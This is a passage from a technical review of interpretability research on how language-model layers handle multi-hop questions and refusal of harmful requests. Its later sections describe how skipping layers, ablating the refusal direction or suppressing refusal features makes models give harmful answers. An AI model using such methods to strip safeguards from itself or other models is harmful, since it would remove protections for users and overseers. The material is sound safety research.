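A strict sequence of lookups can't produce that order. Liu and colleagues suggest that the wording of a long question makes some answers likely from the start, so the model has a tentative answer before it has worked through the chain. Patchscopes can produce spurious matches in early layers, but the four-hop result in Llama 3 8B held up after they applied filters meant to remove such matches.

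An answer that is readable at layer 4 need not control the output. Liu and colleagues found that corrupting early-layer states in Llama 3 8B had much less effect at the last tokens than at the subject's token. The last tokens mattered more in GPT-J, the weaker model. In Llama 3 8B, the early answer therefore seems to be present without determining the output, so a probe that detected it would provide little evidence of when the output is determined.

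### Measuring each layer's effect on later layers

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for postponement without trying to decode any entity. If a model builds later steps on earlier results, removing an early result should change what later layers do. They skipped one layer at a time, mostly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, and measured how the output of each later layer changed:

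relative change = ‖normal output − output with the earlier layer skipped‖ / ‖normal output‖

Here "output" means what the layer adds to the residual stream, and the bars give the length of a vector. A value near 0 means the later layer's output is nearly the same without the earlier layer. Csordás and colleagues took the largest value across tokens and ten school-level maths problems.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model considerably changed the computation in later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed it much less and had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. The second-half layers still mattered for the token being predicted. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these layers mostly refine the current prediction, more or less independently of one another, and don't produce intermediate results for further steps.

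To compare easy and hard problems, they condensed the measurements into a depth score:

depth score = Σ (layer number × layer's effect) / Σ (layer's effect)

The score is based on each layer's effect, which is its average influence on later layers at later tokens. If a model relies more on its upper layers for hard problems, its score should be higher on those problems. The score stayed flat across the five difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and across the number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions. Each level had 20 examples.

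Csordás and colleagues also tested whether later steps within one problem are processed in deeper layers than earlier ones. If so, the tokens for later steps should remain important in deeper layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced one token's state at one layer with an uninformative average and checked whether the answer changed. In an arithmetic example, all the tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the model, and then none of them did. They call the picture for a two-hop question "somewhat less clear", but again they saw no useful computation in the second half of the model.

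*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended these methods to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, comparing everyday sentence completion (HellaSwag), school maths (GSM8K) and competition maths (AIME24). In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, layers stopped cancelling what is in the residual stream and started reinforcing it at layers 43, 46 and 46 for the three tasks. The logit lens came reasonably close to the final prediction at layers 60, 57 and 59. Neither depth rose consistently with difficulty. Versions trained to write long chains of reasoning didn't use more depth either, so their better results probably come from the extra tokens they write.

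The two measures differ by 11 to 17 layers for the same model and task, far more than either differs between tasks. For one small model, the second measure gave layers 20, 1 and 24. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, so they could easily miss a shift of two or three layers on hard problems.

A flat depth score may also arise because the models are not carrying out the extra steps, and so have none to postpone to later layers. Liu and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B answered the full question and all its parts correctly for only 275 of 840 four-hop questions in MQuAKE. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), two-hop recall of birth years without written reasoning began to appear only in the largest training runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Even in those runs, adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of the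 advantage over guessing.

### Early guesses and a fixed decision layer

Gupta and colleagues argue that the depth a model uses does depend on difficulty, but they measure the difficulty of each predicted token, not of the whole question. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the tuned lens's top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, such as determiners and prepositions, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced roughly 80% of these early guesses. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at about layer 5, while nouns and verbs did so closer to layer 20.

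Some of that gap can be explained without extra processing, because a model that predicts "the" by default will be right at an early layer whenever "the" is the next word. The result still shows that a readable early prediction is often provisional.

In a causal test, Gupta and colleagues took the state at the answer position from a question about a sentence's sentiment and copied it into a multiple-choice question at the same layer. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter from A to D when they did this at early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at later ones. The model therefore determines the type of answer at a definite depth, but this test can't show when it selects between A and B.

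In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) studied that choice by using the logit lens to track the ranking of the four letters in four models, with 100 questions from each of four datasets. They define the hard decision layer as the one where the average rank of the eventual answer improves most sharply. The table gives the layer for each model and the accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

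| Model | Decision layer | Accuracy before it | Accuracy after it | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |

Each model's decision layer was the same for CommonsenseQA, for a science dataset that requires combining facts, and for the harder exam questions of MMLU-Pro. On SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions, it did not change in Qwen and Mistral but moved from 18 to 23 in Llama and from 32 to 33 in Granite. The Llama shift is weak evidence that hard questions are processed later, because the model's final accuracy there was only 32%, against 25% for guessing, and the decision layer returned to 18 after fine-tuning on similar questions. Overall, the decision-layer results support the view that models process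 easy and hard questions in the same layers.

The word "decision" fits some of these models better than others. The definition picks the steepest point of an averaged curve, so it gives a single layer even if the answers to individual questions settle at different depths. In Qwen on CommonsenseQA, the eventual answer had an average rank of 1.01 at that layer, so nearly every question was settled. In Llama on MMLU-Pro, the average rank was 1.97, so many answers still changed afterwards.

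The logit lens also shows only the layer at which the answer letter becomes readable. With Roman numerals as labels, Qwen's accuracy was 57% after the decision layer and 77% at the end, compared with 70% and 72% with letters. Part of the jump may therefore come from turning a choice into a letter, and the model could make that choice earlier. Patching activations at the answer position from one question into another with a different correct letter would help find where the model commits to an answer.

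### Family stories with two to ten steps

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, designed a task that controls difficulty more closely. Each prompt is a short story about family relationships that ends with a sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The model has to combine between two and ten relationships to supply "daughter". Every answer is a single token, whereas Csordás and Hu averaged their measurements over long answers. The experiments covered GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 stories of each length.

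They first used the logit lens. In most of the smaller models, accuracy was poor for both short and long stories and began to rise at the same layer. In the largest models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. This is the most direct evidence in ordinary pretrained models that harder questions take more layers.

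They also used patching to follow individual relationships through the model. They changed one word, such as "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changed, and then restored the original state at one layer, either at the changed word or at the last token. Comparing the two positions, as Agarwal did, shows when the information leaves the changed word and when it reaches the last token. They used up to 30 stories for each combination of model and length.

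In longer stories, the information generally left its own token at earlier layers. It also reached the last token earlier on average in stories made up mostly of siblings, but not in stories with more varied relationships. These results go against the simple version of postponement, in which every item in a hard question arrives later. For long stories, the larger models can start moving information at earlier layers and still produce the answer at later ones.

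A story with ten relationships has about five times as many sentences as one with two, so the results don't fully separate the effect of more steps from the effect of longer text. Adding irrelevant sentences to the short stories would help separate them.

Curth and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. When training could change all the weights, accuracy rose at later layers for longer stories, and the models used much more of their depth to combine information across tokens. When training changed only the attention weights, through small added matrices, answers became readable at about the same depth for every story length, although the models still spread the transfer of information over more layers for longer chains. The fully trained models lost their general language ability and some accuracy on stories with 11 to 15 steps, while the others kept both. Curth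 and colleagues suggest that general language modelling needs some layers for other work, which limits how far a model can shift its processing for one hard task.

Csordás and colleagues found that small models they trained from scratch on maths problems used more depth for later steps. The transformer architecture therefore allows the depth used to vary with difficulty, and how much it varies depends on training.

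### Layers used and the arrival of one item

A model can start the second step of a question late without using more layers for harder questions. Suppose it always identifies the bridge entity by about layer 9 and looks up the next fact from about layer 13. Biran and colleagues would see the second step start late, and Csordás and colleagues would see the same layers used for every question. If a question needed a third lookup, the model would not use deeper layers for it. It would fail or guess, which is what many of the results on longer chains look like.

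The depth score is also poorly suited to detecting the late arrival of a single item. In a hypothetical 32-layer model where every layer has an effect of 1, the score is the average layer number, 16.5. If a hard question moves one unit of effect from layer 12 to layer 20, the score rises only to 16.75. That shift could decide whether an ablation at layer 15 works, but it would be hard to see in an average over 20 examples. The score also counts only effects on later tokens, while the second hop in Biran and colleagues' experiments happens at the last token and helps predict the next word.

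Erasing a token's state has a different limitation, which is that it shows when information leaves that token, not when the model finishes using it. If the last token collects the numbers around the middle of the model and then does the sum alone, as Llama-3-8B could in the experiment by Mamidanna and colleagues, erasing any of the numbers' own tokens after that point would not affect the answer. Csordás and colleagues would then see the pattern they observed, even though the model had not yet done the sum.

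Some disagreement remains despite these differences. Csordás and colleagues argue that models don't build on intermediate results in the second half of their layers, whereas Curth and colleagues found that larger models need several more layers for longer stories. The evidence for a mostly fixed schedule seems stronger for the pretrained models tested so far. But the exceptions are among the larger models in the family-story experiment, so assuming that the schedule stays fixed in much larger ones would be risky.

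### What to expect from an intervention at a fixed layer

The views make different predictions for someone who chooses a layer using easy inputs and then applies the intervention to hard ones.

| View | Ablation at the answer position | Ablation at the item's own token |
|---|---|---|
| Same schedule for all inputs | The chosen layer also works for hard inputs | The chosen layer also works for hard inputs |
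| Harder inputs are processed later | May come before the item has arrived | Still in time |
| Items in longer inputs move earlier | The item has already arrived, but the model may have started to use it | May come after the item has left |

The results of a probe at the answer position follow the middle column of the table. The effect of adding a steering vector depends less on when information reaches that position, as in the invented example with two cues.

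Even with a fixed schedule, one layer may not suit every use of a fact. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, although they changed weights, not activations. Their method rewrites part of one MLP so that the model recalls a false fact, for example that the Burj Khalifa is in Spain. They edited GPT-J-6B at different layers and asked it two-hop questions that used the edited fact in either the first or the second step.

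| Edited layer | Correct when the fact is the first step | Correct when the fact is the second step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% |

The first column is weak evidence about timing, because late edits also worked badly on reworded one-step questions. When first-step facts were edited, accuracy on these questions fell from 92.5% for edits at layer 5 to 31.7% for edits at layer 20. For second-step facts, it fell similarly, from 79.7% to 28.1%, but accuracy on the two-hop questions rose. This is expected if the second lookup happens in later layers, where an edit at layer 5 can no longer affect it.

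Editing six layers between 5 and 20 raised accuracy for second-step facts to 39.8% but lowered it for first-step facts to 23.3%. Some of the gain may be spurious, because He and colleagues found that edited models tend to give the edited answer whatever the question, and for second-step facts that answer is also the correct one. In a separate test, the share of related facts that the edit left intact fell from 76% with layer 5 alone to 17% with all six layers. Editing more layers therefore reached more of the places where the model uses the fact, but it also changed more answers that should have stayed the same.

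## Refusal: from recognising harm to declining the request

Refusing a harmful request is like answering a two-step question, because the model has to detect that the request is harmful and then use that result to produce a refusal. If the refusal forms in later layers, a probe could detect harm at a layer where the refusal has not yet formed. Strengthening the harm signal at that layer might then fail to change the answer.

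Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that one difference-of-means direction mediates refusal in chat models, and that adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024). Researchers often also used this direction to measure harmfulness, which assumes that detecting harm and refusing are the same thing inside the model.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

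After the user's last word, the chat template adds a few fixed tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's. The answer position is the last of these tokens. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the model's state at the answer position with its state at the last token of the request. Both positions can attend to the whole request, so a difference between the two states reflects what the model has computed at each position, not how much of the request it can access there.

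At each position, Zhao and colleagues located two clusters of states, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless one. At the answer position this reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model went on to refuse them. The researchers also checked neighbouring tokens and found that requests grouped by harmfulness only at the last token of the request.

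The harmfulness direction is the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters at that token. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding either direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone can't show that the two do different things.

To separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues followed the request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The model normally answers "No" for a request about making a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly"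 to "No".

The bomb result is more informative. If the refusal direction made a request seem more harmful, it should have reinforced "Certainly", but it seems to promote negative words whatever the question is. This also weakens the cake result, because a direction that pushes towards "No" would produce "No" even if the model's judgement had changed. In an online discussion of their work, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the effect may be shallower than a decision not to answer, and described the direction as eliciting refusal tokens.

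Llorente-Saguer (2026) found in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that a linear direction separates harmful from harmless requests in 12 models. These included base models, which have had no chat training, and models altered to stop them refusing. The ability to detect harm therefore doesn't depend on the ability to refuse.

### Skipping later layers

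In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) tested how much refusal depends on the later layers. They started with systems that skip layers to save computation. In these systems, a small trained component called a router decides which layers to run for each token. One of them, FlexiDepth, always runs the first 16 of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and can skip any of the others.

On harmful requests from the WildJailbreak dataset, the full model gave harmful answers 8.33% of the time and FlexiDepth 41.67%. DiffSkip, which skips only MLPs, gave them 31.25% of the time. General knowledge declined much less, with FlexiDepth scoring 65.5% on the MMLU exam questions and the full model 67.0%. FlexiDepth also refused 12% of harmless requests, compared with 4.4% for the full model, so skipping layers made the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

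Li and Harris then ran FlexiDepth's skipped layers again, either while the model read the prompt, while it wrote the answer, or both.

| When the skipped layers run | Harmful answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 41.67% | 12.0% |
| While reading the prompt | 9.6% | 27.6% |
| While writing the answer | 36.4% | 4.8% |
| Both | 7.6% | 7.2% |

Restoring the skipped layers both while the model reads the prompt and while it answers brings harmful answers back to about the full model's rate, so skipping causes nearly all of the increase. Most of the relevant computation happens in layers 17 to 32 during prompt reading. Running those layers only at that stage also makes the model refuse too often, and running them during the answer as well corrects most of that. Other models may divide the computation differently between the two phases. The next section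 describes one, Sarvam-30B, that assembles refusal during generation.

Restoring a single layer during prompt reading sometimes had a large effect. On one set of prompts where FlexiDepth gave harmful answers half the time, restoring layer 18 or 20 lowered the rate to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 lowered it only to 46.9%, and layer 32 made no difference. These percentages are consistent with a sample as small as 32 prompts, so the ranking of individual layers is uncertain.

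### Detecting harm at layer 16

Li and Harris also trained a linear probe at each layer on the state at the answer position. The layer 16 probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. But for 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the layer 20 probe scored the prompt as harmful and the model still gave a harmful answer.

This need not conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that states at the answer position group by behaviour. They measured distance to a cluster, which depends on the whole state, whereas a probe needs only one direction that separates the classes. Information about harm can therefore remain readable at the answer position even when most of the state resembles that of an accepted request.

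To test whether a single later layer could still change the outcome, Li and Harris ran or skipped one layer while the model read the prompt. One prompt asked for a 500-word exposé based on sensitive, unverified claims from the internet. The layer-16 probe scored this request as clearly harmful, but the model wrote the exposé when it skipped layer 20 and refused when it ran layer 20.

Such reversals were rare. Skipping one later layer changed a refusal to a harmful answer in six prompt-layer pairs and left 170 refusals unchanged, a rate of about 3%. Running a missing layer changed a harmful answer to a refusal in one pair. One later layer can therefore decide the outcome for some prompts, but the counts are far too small to show which layers tend to do so. Together with the large effect of skipping many layers, these results suggest that refusal depends on many later layers, few of which are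 decisive alone. Lad and colleagues similarly found that models usually tolerate the loss of one middle layer.

Li and Harris also copied the answer position's state at layer 16 from a harmful prompt into a harmless one. The harmful prompt asked for a tutorial that teaches attackers to exploit authentication flaws, and the harmless one asked for a tutorial that teaches developers to find and repair them. With the copied state, the model's response to the harmless prompt began with a statement that it couldn't provide tutorials, but went on to outline how developers can repair the flaws. A random replacement of the same size did not produce this opening.

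In this example, the copied state carried a tendency to refuse but did not replace the task. The model could still read the task from the request's own tokens in layers after 16, much as Agarwal found that a country stays available at its own token until late layers. This result comes from only one pair of prompts, and the partial refusal wouldn't have counted as a safe response if the task had been harmful.

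More computation is not always safer. Li and Harris's system trains the router on whether complete answers are safe. The router learns to run layers that FlexiDepth skips and to skip some that FlexiDepth runs. The system lowered the rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 41.67% to 30.21%, still well above the full model's 8.33%.

### What refusal depends on in four models

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines what information a refusal depends on and at what depth in the model it becomes fixed. The tests used pairs of similar requests, such as one about handling an employer's funds honestly and one about embezzling them. Reblitz-Richardson patched activations from one request into the other along only a chosen set of directions, then measured what fraction of the full patch's effect on the refusal direction remained. One set contained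 only a harm direction, and others contained up to 16 directions that distinguish moral from neutral text. For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson ran the same test on a direction for moral judgement.

| Model | What refusal depends on | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Harm: 16 moral directions carry 0.24 of the effect, against 0.66 for moral judgement | At or after layer 16 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | More than harm (0.54 for moral directions, 0.38 for harm alone), but how much more is unclear | Still responds in both directions at layer 14 of 28 |
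| Llama-3.1-8B | Broad moral content (0.85, against 0.79 for moral judgement) | Before layer 16 of 32 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Harm, based on correlation only | Open to change while the model writes its reasoning |

In Llama, patching harmless content into a harmful request lowered the refusal signal at layers 8, 12 and 14. At layer 16 the change was −0.014, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Patching harmful content into a harmless request at layer 16 still raised the signal, by 0.142. By that layer, new evidence of harm can still strengthen Llama's refusal signal, but removing the evidence no longer weakens it. In OLMo, which also has 32 layers, removing evidence of harm at layer 16 still had a clear effect. Whether a given layer comes before or after commitment can therefore differ between models, even when they have the same number of layers.

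GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning before it answers. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted an argument that a harmless request would assist a harmful act, the model refused in all seven cases. Activations at the end of the prompt cannot capture a decision that depends on text the model has not yet written.

The panel has only four models, which differ in size, training and architecture, so we can't tell from this panel why they commit at different depths. Most of the patching results measure movement along the refusal direction rather than whether the model refuses. In a series of requests of increasing severity, OLMo refused only about 17% of the most severe ones. The gap between its refusal and judgement results is also uncertain. One estimate from 42 pairs of requests was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39.

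Reblitz-Richardson also repeated Zhao and colleagues' test, in which a model must say whether a request could cause harm. Adding the harm direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. A long enough vector in any direction can change an answer by disturbing the model, so a stricter control compared the harm direction with random directions of the same length. The Llama result failed this control, in which the harm direction reversed none of Llama's answers and pushed them slightly towards "safe". Zhao and colleagues used earlier Llama models, so this doesn't refute their result, but the causal evidence from this replication comes only from Qwen.

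### Where the refusal signal comes from

In OLMo, no single component produces the refusal signal at the answer position. Reblitz-Richardson traced how much each attention head writes along the refusal direction by layer 16. The strongest head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' specific contribution, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLPs supplied 38% of the total signal. Nine of the ten strongest heads are in layers 13 to 16, so measuring the refusal direction at layer 12 would miss nearly all of their output. This resembles the invented example with two cues, except that the signal arrives in many small parts.

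In the same model, ablating the refusal direction at layer 16 surprisingly raised refusals from 62 to 78 out of 100 harmful requests. The model began refusing 33 requests and stopped refusing 17. Ablating five random directions, one at a time, didn't change which requests it refused. Deferral or self-repair could explain why most of the original refusals survived, but this experiment can't distinguish between them.

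Refusal may also have several components that vary differently across layers. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied two in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 42-layer chat model. One relates to harmful requests and the other to questions about the model itself, such as requests to reveal its hidden instructions. They suppressed features associated with each component at three layers and had another model score, from 0 to 5, how fully the answers complied. The table shows how much suppressing each component raised the scores on its own type of request.

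| Layer | Harm component | Self-reference component |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 31 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The harm component has almost no effect at layer 9 and a clear effect at layer 20. At layer 31, suppressing it also raised compliance on questions about the model itself by 0.65. The features involved respond to material such as step-by-step guides at layer 9, and to apologies and safety warnings at layer 31. Khindkar and Povarova conclude that late layers handle the language of refusal more than the type of request.

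This profile has only three points, so the harm component could begin to matter anywhere between layers 9 and 20. Each score comes from about 20 prompts. The self-reference component's effects are too small to support conclusions about its timing, and the interval for its effect at layer 20 includes zero.

Adding a vector at layer 20 changed the wording of the model's refusals but not its decision to refuse. Khindkar and Povarova took the difference between mean activations on harmful and ordinary requests, and added it while the model responded to ten questions about itself, most of which it already refused. Words and phrases about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random vectors produced at most 2.16. When they instead activated harm features on ordinary questions, the model refused 8 of 50. For example, it declined to explain how to learn Spanish, saying that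 language learning is "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor".

The later layers tolerated less steering. At layer 31, a strength of 1.5 made every output incoherent, whereas layer 20 tolerated a strength of 2. A layer can therefore be late enough to contain the refusal signal but still be a poor place to add more of it.

### How an added refusal vector reaches the output

A vector added in the middle of the model affects the output only through the remaining layers. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced this effect in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They added a refusal vector at one layer, at every token of the prompt and the answer, then estimated how much of the steering effect passes along each connection, or edge, between two later components.

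About 10% of the edges were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect on the model's token choices, and the remaining edges reproduced almost none of it. In Gemma and Llama, vectors from three different training methods pointed in quite different directions but used largely the same edges.

They also blocked particular routes while steering. The table shows the share of harmless requests that each model refused.

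| Route blocked | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Changes to attention weights | 97% | 86% | 93% |
| Changes to attention values | 43% | 1% | 51% |
| Direct effect on MLPs | 71% | 47% | 38% |

An added refusal vector works mainly by changing what later heads move and what MLPs receive, and hardly at all by changing which positions those heads attend to. This supports an assumption in the invented example, that the head at layer 20 brings the same information to the answer position whether or not steering has changed the activations there.

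The way the vector was applied may explain part of this result. If every token carries the same added vector, a head picks it up wherever it looks. With an added vector s, the extra output of a head is roughly

extra output = s × (the head's value and output matrices)

apart from rescaling. The direction of this output depends on the vector and the head but not on the request. Steering only the answer position would make the weights more important, because a head would pick up the vector only when it read that position.

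The formula also helps explain why a refusal vector makes models decline harmless requests. The vector has the same effect through these heads whether or not the request is harmful. In Gemma 2 2B, one head turned the vector into a signal for words such as "forbidden", even when the vector had no clear meaning under the logit lens.

Cheng and colleagues tested only the layer that worked best for each model (15 in Gemma, 12 in Llama and 20 in Qwen). Their results show how steering at a good layer works, but not why other layers work less well. Steering at an earlier layer leaves more components to carry the vector, but also gives later layers more opportunities to weaken it.

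### What a site in the middle layers can control

A middle layer may be enough for monitoring, because a monitor can act on the harm signal without waiting for the model to refuse. Zhao and colleagues propose such a monitor, Latent Guard, which classifies requests by their position relative to the harmful and harmless clusters and can cut off the model's response. Its accuracy was comparable to or better than that of Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model with 8 billion parameters. They also found that the harmfulness direction varies between types of risk, so a monitor trained on one type may miss another. A harm probe also can't reliably predict whether the model will refuse, as the 62 prompts in the SafeDepth experiment show.

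Adding a refusal vector in the middle layers can make a model refuse even if it hasn't yet assembled its own refusal signal there, because later components carry the vector to the output. But the vector doesn't make the model better at judging which requests to refuse. A developer could add it only when a harm probe on the middle layers fires, though the probe's false alarms would then cause unnecessary refusals.

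Strengthening the harm signal instead would leave more of the decision to the model, but it depends on later layers turning that signal into a refusal. The failed Llama control and the partial refusal in the authentication example suggest that they do not always do this. Another option is fine-tuning, which *HARC* (2026) uses to link the harmfulness and refusal directions at both prompt and response positions, so that refusal follows more closely from detected harm.

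## Refusal in Sarvam-30B, a multilingual reasoning model

A chat model may refuse a harmful request in English but answer the same request in a language with less training data. Either the model fails to detect the harm in that language, or it detects the harm and still doesn't refuse. Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied this gap in Sarvam-30B in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* and concluded that the model does detect the harm. They also argue that it assembles its refusal as it generates the response, so an intervention may have to act at every generated token as well as at the right layer.

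Sarvam-30B is an open model from the Indian company Sarvam AI. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces the usual single MLP with many small networks, called experts, and uses a router to pick a few of them for each token. Sarvam AI's documentation, *Sarvam-30B (Deprecated)*, lists 128 experts and 30 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for each token. The model has only 19 layers, and by default it writes out its reasoning before it answers. According to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, its training emphasised the ten most-spoken Indian languages and included safety examples specific to India.

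### A harm direction shared across languages

Kompella and Mahajan used paired prompts in six languages, including English. At layer 11, the harm directions for English and for the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the model represents harm in much the same way in each language. Steering along the harm direction changed whether the model refused.

A larger experiment supports the view that models can still detect harmful requests in languages where they often fail to refuse them. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three ordinary chat models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the languages with the most web text, but only 43.9% in those with the least, such as Swahili and Khmer. A harm direction taken from the first group still separated harmful from harmless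 prompts in the second, with an AUROC above 0.85 for most languages. But harmful prompts in the second group scored lower along this direction and needed a larger added vector to reach the highest refusal rate. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so the 0.9 in Sarvam-30B doesn't show that the harm signal is equally strong in every language.

By contrast, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that prompts in the languages it studied were only weakly connected to the activations that mark harm in English. That evidence is correlational, and Sarvam-30B may differ because its training weighted Indian languages heavily.

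In Sarvam-30B, the change in activations that produces the refusal comes in later layers and is nearly perpendicular to the harm direction. We can conclude little from this angle alone, because random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016. It is also consistent with the steering result, since later layers can read one direction and write another. But because the two directions are nearly perpendicular, ablating the harm direction after those layers have written the refusal into the activations would leave most of it in place.

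### Adding the harm direction once

Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction once, at layer 10, and used the logit lens to track the log-probability of a refusal token through the later layers. A gain of 1.70 in log-probability multiplies the token's probability by e^1.70, or about 5.5.

| Layer read | Gain in log-probability | Probability multiplied by | Share of the first gain |
|---|---|---|---|
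| 10 | 1.70 | 5.5 | 100% |
| 12 | 1.62 | 5.1 | 95% |
| 14 | 0.62 | 1.9 | 36% |
| 18 | none left | 1 | 0% |

The paper states that the gain decays within about two layers, but its figures show the gain almost intact two layers later. Most of the loss occurs between layers 12 and 14, so that range is a better place to start looking for the components that undo the steering than the layers directly above layer 10.

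The middle-layer values are uncertain. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the logit lens as informative in the final third of a network and often meaningless in early layers. In a 19-layer model, the final third begins at about layer 13, so the readings at layers 10 and 12 are doubtful. Gupta and colleagues found that the lens ranked uncommon tokens highest in early layers, probably because it could not decode those states. A tuned lens would reduce this problem, but it is trained to match the final prediction, and Barez and colleagues warn that it can therefore hide intermediate steps.

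The gain at layer 10 also requires no processing by the model. Apart from rescaling, adding a vector αv changes the lens's scores by

change in scores = W·αv

where W is the output matrix. The 1.70 therefore measures mainly how far the added vector already favours the refusal token. The reading at layer 18 is the most reliable, because near the top of the model the lens is close to the real output. After a single addition, the refusal token ends up no more likely than before.

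### Adding it at every generation step

Kompella and Mahajan also re-applied the harm direction at every generation step, which restored refusal in 65% of cases and made the model refuse 4% of benign prompts. They take the difference between this result and the result of adding the direction once as evidence that the model builds up its refusal over many tokens.

The contrast between the two results is only indirect, because one is the probability of a single token after one pass through the layers and the other is the share of complete responses that are refusals. Sarvam-30B normally reasons before it answers, so a refusal word may be an unlikely next token even when the model will refuse later. Repeating both measurements with the reasoning turned off, which Sarvam AI allows, would show how much the effect depends on the written reasoning, but Kompella and Mahajan did not run this control.

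Repeated steering also adds far more of the vector in total. *One Token Can Be Enough* derives how strongly to steer one position in order to imitate weaker steering at many:

single strength = repeated strength × (total attention to all steered positions ÷ attention to the single position)

If a later token attends equally to 20 steered positions, steering just one of them would take 20 times the strength to have the same effect. This calculation describes one attention head and is exact only if steering leaves the attention weights unchanged. Still, a vector that fails when added at one position might succeed there at a higher strength. However, a model may not tolerate proportionally more strength when only one position is steered. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* used the same maximum strength for steering every output token as for steering only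 the last prompt token.

Behavioural tests in other models suggest that a brief intervention can be enough. *One Token Can Be Enough* steered only the last prompt token, or five tokens starting there, in Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, tuning the strength separately for each schedule. The short interventions often had much of the effect of steering throughout, including on refusals of harmful requests, and did less damage to general abilities. In one example, steering a single token led OLMo 3 7B to begin with "Sorry" and then refuse to explain how to make a synthetic opioid. In maths problems, early steering still affected the format of the final answer after long reasoning.

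The effect of a brief intervention can persist by two routes. The steered model may write a different word, which becomes part of the text it continues, or it may read the altered states it stored for earlier tokens when processing later ones. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) relies on the second route, changing the stored keys and values once after the prompt and leaving later steps alone. Neither the experiments in *One Token Can Be Enough* nor the 65% result in Sarvam-30B can distinguish the two routes. A researcher could test the first by copying the text that Sarvam-30B writes under steering into an unsteered run. If the model still refused, the text would be enough to carry the effect.

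### The layer still matters

Even with repeated steering, the result depended heavily on the layer. Steering along the harm direction restored refusal in 93% of cases at layer 8 but in only 29% at layer 14. The samples are small, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance. The model has about ten layers left after layer 8 to turn the harm signal into a refusal, but only about four after layer 14.

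Agarwal's entity steering instead worked best in late layers, probably because a late entity vector already encoded the answer. A harm vector still has to pass through the components that convert a harm representation into refusal. The latest layer where steering works therefore depends on how much processing the vector still needs.

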